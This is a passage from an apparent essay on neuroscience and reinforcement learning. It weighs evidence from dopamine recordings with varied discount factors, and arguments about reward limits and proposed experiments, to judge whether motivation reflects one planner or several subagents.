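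The early part of the route is fairly clear from those experiments. According to *Need selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses*, a lack of food activates one group of neurons in the hypothalamus, and a lack of water activates others in and around the subfornical organ. Thirst makes dopamine neurons in rats respond more strongly to a signal for water, and so does a hormone that makes rats drink. Hunger and a hormone that makes rats eat don't have this effect. Max Planck Neuroscience's *What drives our cravings for food and drink?* describes specialised "thirst" and "hunger" neurons in the amygdala of mice, which also work through distinct circuits.

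All this is good evidence for several rewards, or at least for several needs that change what a reward is worth. Millidge and colleagues would also expect it from a single planner that weights separate values by present need. A thirst subagent would also need its own record of which actions had brought water, and that record would have to influence what the animal tries next. If the separate lines only supply the weights for a shared evaluation, the animal has one planner with two need signals.

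### Neurons with different horizons

A committee whose members differ in patience would need learners with different discount factors. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for them in mice. They taught eight mice that each of four smells meant a drop of water after a different delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. They recorded 78 identified dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 with clear enough responses.

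Some neurons responded strongly only to the smell that signalled water almost at once. In others the response declined gradually as the delay grew. A constant discount factor fitted the individual neurons better than a hyperbola did, and the factors varied widely (mean 0.56 per second, standard deviation 0.21). This matches the model in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009), whose small learners discount hyperbolically only when combined.

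In another task the mice watched a virtual corridor move past them for 7.35 seconds until they reached the water. The team analysed 90 neurons from 13 mice. On the way to the water, some neurons steadily increased their firing, some steadily decreased it, and others switched between the two. Differences in discount factor accounted for much of this variety. The team recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks on the same day. Neurons with a long horizon in one task tended to have a long horizon in the other, with a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that the horizon is partly a property of the cell.

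A single planner can also benefit from neurons with different horizons, because together they reveal when a reward will come. These neurons therefore need not be the patient and impatient members of a committee. The bun worth 10 units, two steps away, has a value of 8.1 at γ = 0.9 and 2.5 at γ = 0.5, a ratio of 3.24. Doubling the bun's worth to 20 doubles both values and leaves the ratio unchanged, while moving the bun one step further away raises the ratio to 5.83. A learner with both values can therefore tell a small reward that is near from a large one that is far away, which it couldn't do with only one value. In the simulations by Masset and colleagues, the values affect behaviour indirectly, as information that another process uses to work out what to do.

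The recordings also do not establish how many learners there are. The corridor data fit a model in which all the neurons help to improve one shared set of values about as well as they fit one in which each neuron contributes to its own values. Masset and colleagues treat these models as the two ends of a range, with any amount of mixing possible between them. The neurons' horizons did not correlate with how early the mice began to lick in expectation of water, though they might have if neurons with shorter horizons made a mouse more impatient.

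Margarida Sousa and colleagues reported similar findings from 43 identified neurons in six mice in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025). The neurons differed in how they responded to reward size and in how they discounted delay. From less than half a second of activity, the researchers could reconstruct a map of how much water the mouse expected and when. Sousa explains in her doctoral thesis (2024) that such a map preserves information that ordinary learning loses by keeping only an average, such as whether a reward is sometimes small and soon and sometimes large and late. Unlike Masset's team, Sousa's found that the times predicted by the neurons were related to the animals' anticipatory behaviour. In an account by Harvard MCB, the department where Masset's team did much of its work, the senior researcher Naoshige Uchida says that the two groups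 worked independently and essentially replicated each other's findings.

Evidence for separate learners is stronger in the regions that receive dopamine than in the midbrain, where the dopamine neurons are. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that three regions of the rat striatum receive prediction errors with different time horizons, longest in the ventral part and shortest in the dorsolateral part. If each region uses the errors it receives to correct its own values, the rat has at least three learners. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes two presumed dopamine neurons in the monkey midbrain. One, deep in the midbrain, had a discount factor (γ) of 0.66, and the other, nearer the surface, responded only to immediate reward.

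These learners are all trained on the same reward, so they could be subagents only in the sense of having different degrees of patience. Their horizons are also very short. At Masset's average discount factor of 0.56 per second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 0.3 per cent of its value, so such neurons alone cannot make up either the patient or the impatient part of a student deciding about a thesis.

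### Can one number represent a body with limits?

Hamidi and Deacon also make an argument that doesn't rely on recordings. They grant that one reward can combine many drives, but object that bodies have lethal limits. An animal has to keep its temperature within a range rather than get as warm as possible, and they argue that a single reward can't represent some goals of this kind.

Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible but must keep its average risk of death to 1 per cent a day. Foraging brings 10 units of food at a risk of 2 per cent, and staying at home brings nothing at no risk. Foraging every day breaks the limit. The best the animal can do is toss a coin each day to decide whether to forage, which brings an average of 5 units a day at an average risk of exactly 1 per cent. If this goal is expressed as a single reward, tossing the coin earns, on average, halfway between what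 foraging earns and what staying at home earns. One of those two must then earn at least as much as the coin toss, so no single reward makes the coin toss strictly better than both.

The animal also breaks a rule that economists call independence. It prefers staying at home to foraging, because foraging is over the limit, yet it prefers an even chance of foraging or staying at home to staying at home for certain. Anyone who maximises average reward and prefers one option to another will also prefer the better option to a gamble between the two.

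A defender of the single reward can reply that the animal's need for food is part of its situation. Suppose food counts as 10 after a day without any and 2 after a day of eating, and death counts as a loss of 300. A 2 per cent risk of death then subtracts 6 from the score for foraging. Foraging scores 10 − 6 = 4 when the animal is hungry, so it goes out, and 2 − 6 = −4 the next day, so it stays in. It forages every other day, at an average risk of 1 per cent, without a coin or a separate limit.

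The reply works for most limits that a body has. A temperature of 43 degrees is dangerous because of what it does to the animal now, and a reward that depends on the animal's state can include that. A single reward fails in the example because the limit is on the average risk over many possible days, and it isn't obvious that any animal has such a goal. Hamidi and Deacon move rather quickly from lethal limits to limits on averages. If an animal did have a goal that limited its average risk, changing the weights would reproduce its behaviour only in circumstances for which somebody had chosen the right weights.

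Even if Hamidi and Deacon are completely right, the student still has only one planner. A single planner can reject every plan that breaks a limit and choose the best of the rest, just as a cook can rule out dishes with nuts for one guest and then pick the tastiest of the others. The limit requires an evaluation signal that other signals can't outweigh, but not a separate part that makes its own plans.

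### Observations that would separate the models

Separate evaluation signals can resemble separate bids, so the best time to look for a difference between the models is just before evaluation, when an option first comes to mind. Byrnes's thought generator learns what to propose from the overall evaluation, whereas a subagent learns this only from its own objective.

An experiment could use two options with the same total and a different composition. Suppose the student has tried both of these equally often:

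| | Comfort | Esteem | Total | Total when exhausted (comfort × 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nap in the library | 5 | −6 | −1 | 4 |
| Sort old notes | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Now she is exhausted for the first time since she learned about them. Both models predict that she will take the nap if she thinks of it. But a generator trained on totals would not tend to suggest the nap before the notes, whereas a comfort subagent would propose it immediately. The word "nap" would spoil the test with people, because everybody associates tiredness with sleep. Researchers would have to use unfamiliar options with arbitrary names, or study rats and read from their brain activity which route they imagine first. They could give the animal a need it has never had before, as in the salt-lever experiment, so that the generator could not have learned what to suggest in that state.

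Blocking can test whether credit reaches one part but not another. Suppose an animal learns that a tone predicts water worth 5 units. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone and delivers food worth 5 units instead of the water. If the animal computes a single prediction error, that error is 5 − 5 = 0, and the animal learns nothing about the light. If it computes a separate error for each interest, food is 5 better than expected and water is 5 worse, so the light gains value for food.

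Existing results are mixed. In some conditioning experiments, one kind of reward blocks learning about another, which suggests a shared error. But when Yuji Takahashi and colleagues (2017) switched rats between two equally liked flavours of milk, dopamine neurons responded to the change. A clear finding of separate credit would count against a learner that stores only totals, but not against the planner of Millidge and colleagues, which also has a separate error for every kind of reward. The test is therefore most useful together with the one about what comes to mind.

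The most direct evidence for a committee would be two plans in progress at once. Kenneth Kay and colleagues (2020) recorded from the hippocampus, a region that represents places, while rats approached a fork in a maze. The activity alternated between the two paths as often as eight times a second, with only one path represented in each cycle. A single planner that considers one path at a time should produce this pattern, but so would two planners that had to take turns using the hippocampus.

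To distinguish the two models, researchers could make an animal hungry and thirsty, place food and water several steps away in different directions, and record from many brain regions at once. If there are two planners, each should keep working while the other uses the map. If the steps to the water appeared in one group of neurons while a different group was still working through the steps to the food, and if lengthening the route to the food didn't delay the plan for the water, the results would be very hard to explain with a single planner. At half a second per step, a single planner would need five seconds to work through a four-step route and a six-step route, while two planners working at the same time would need three.
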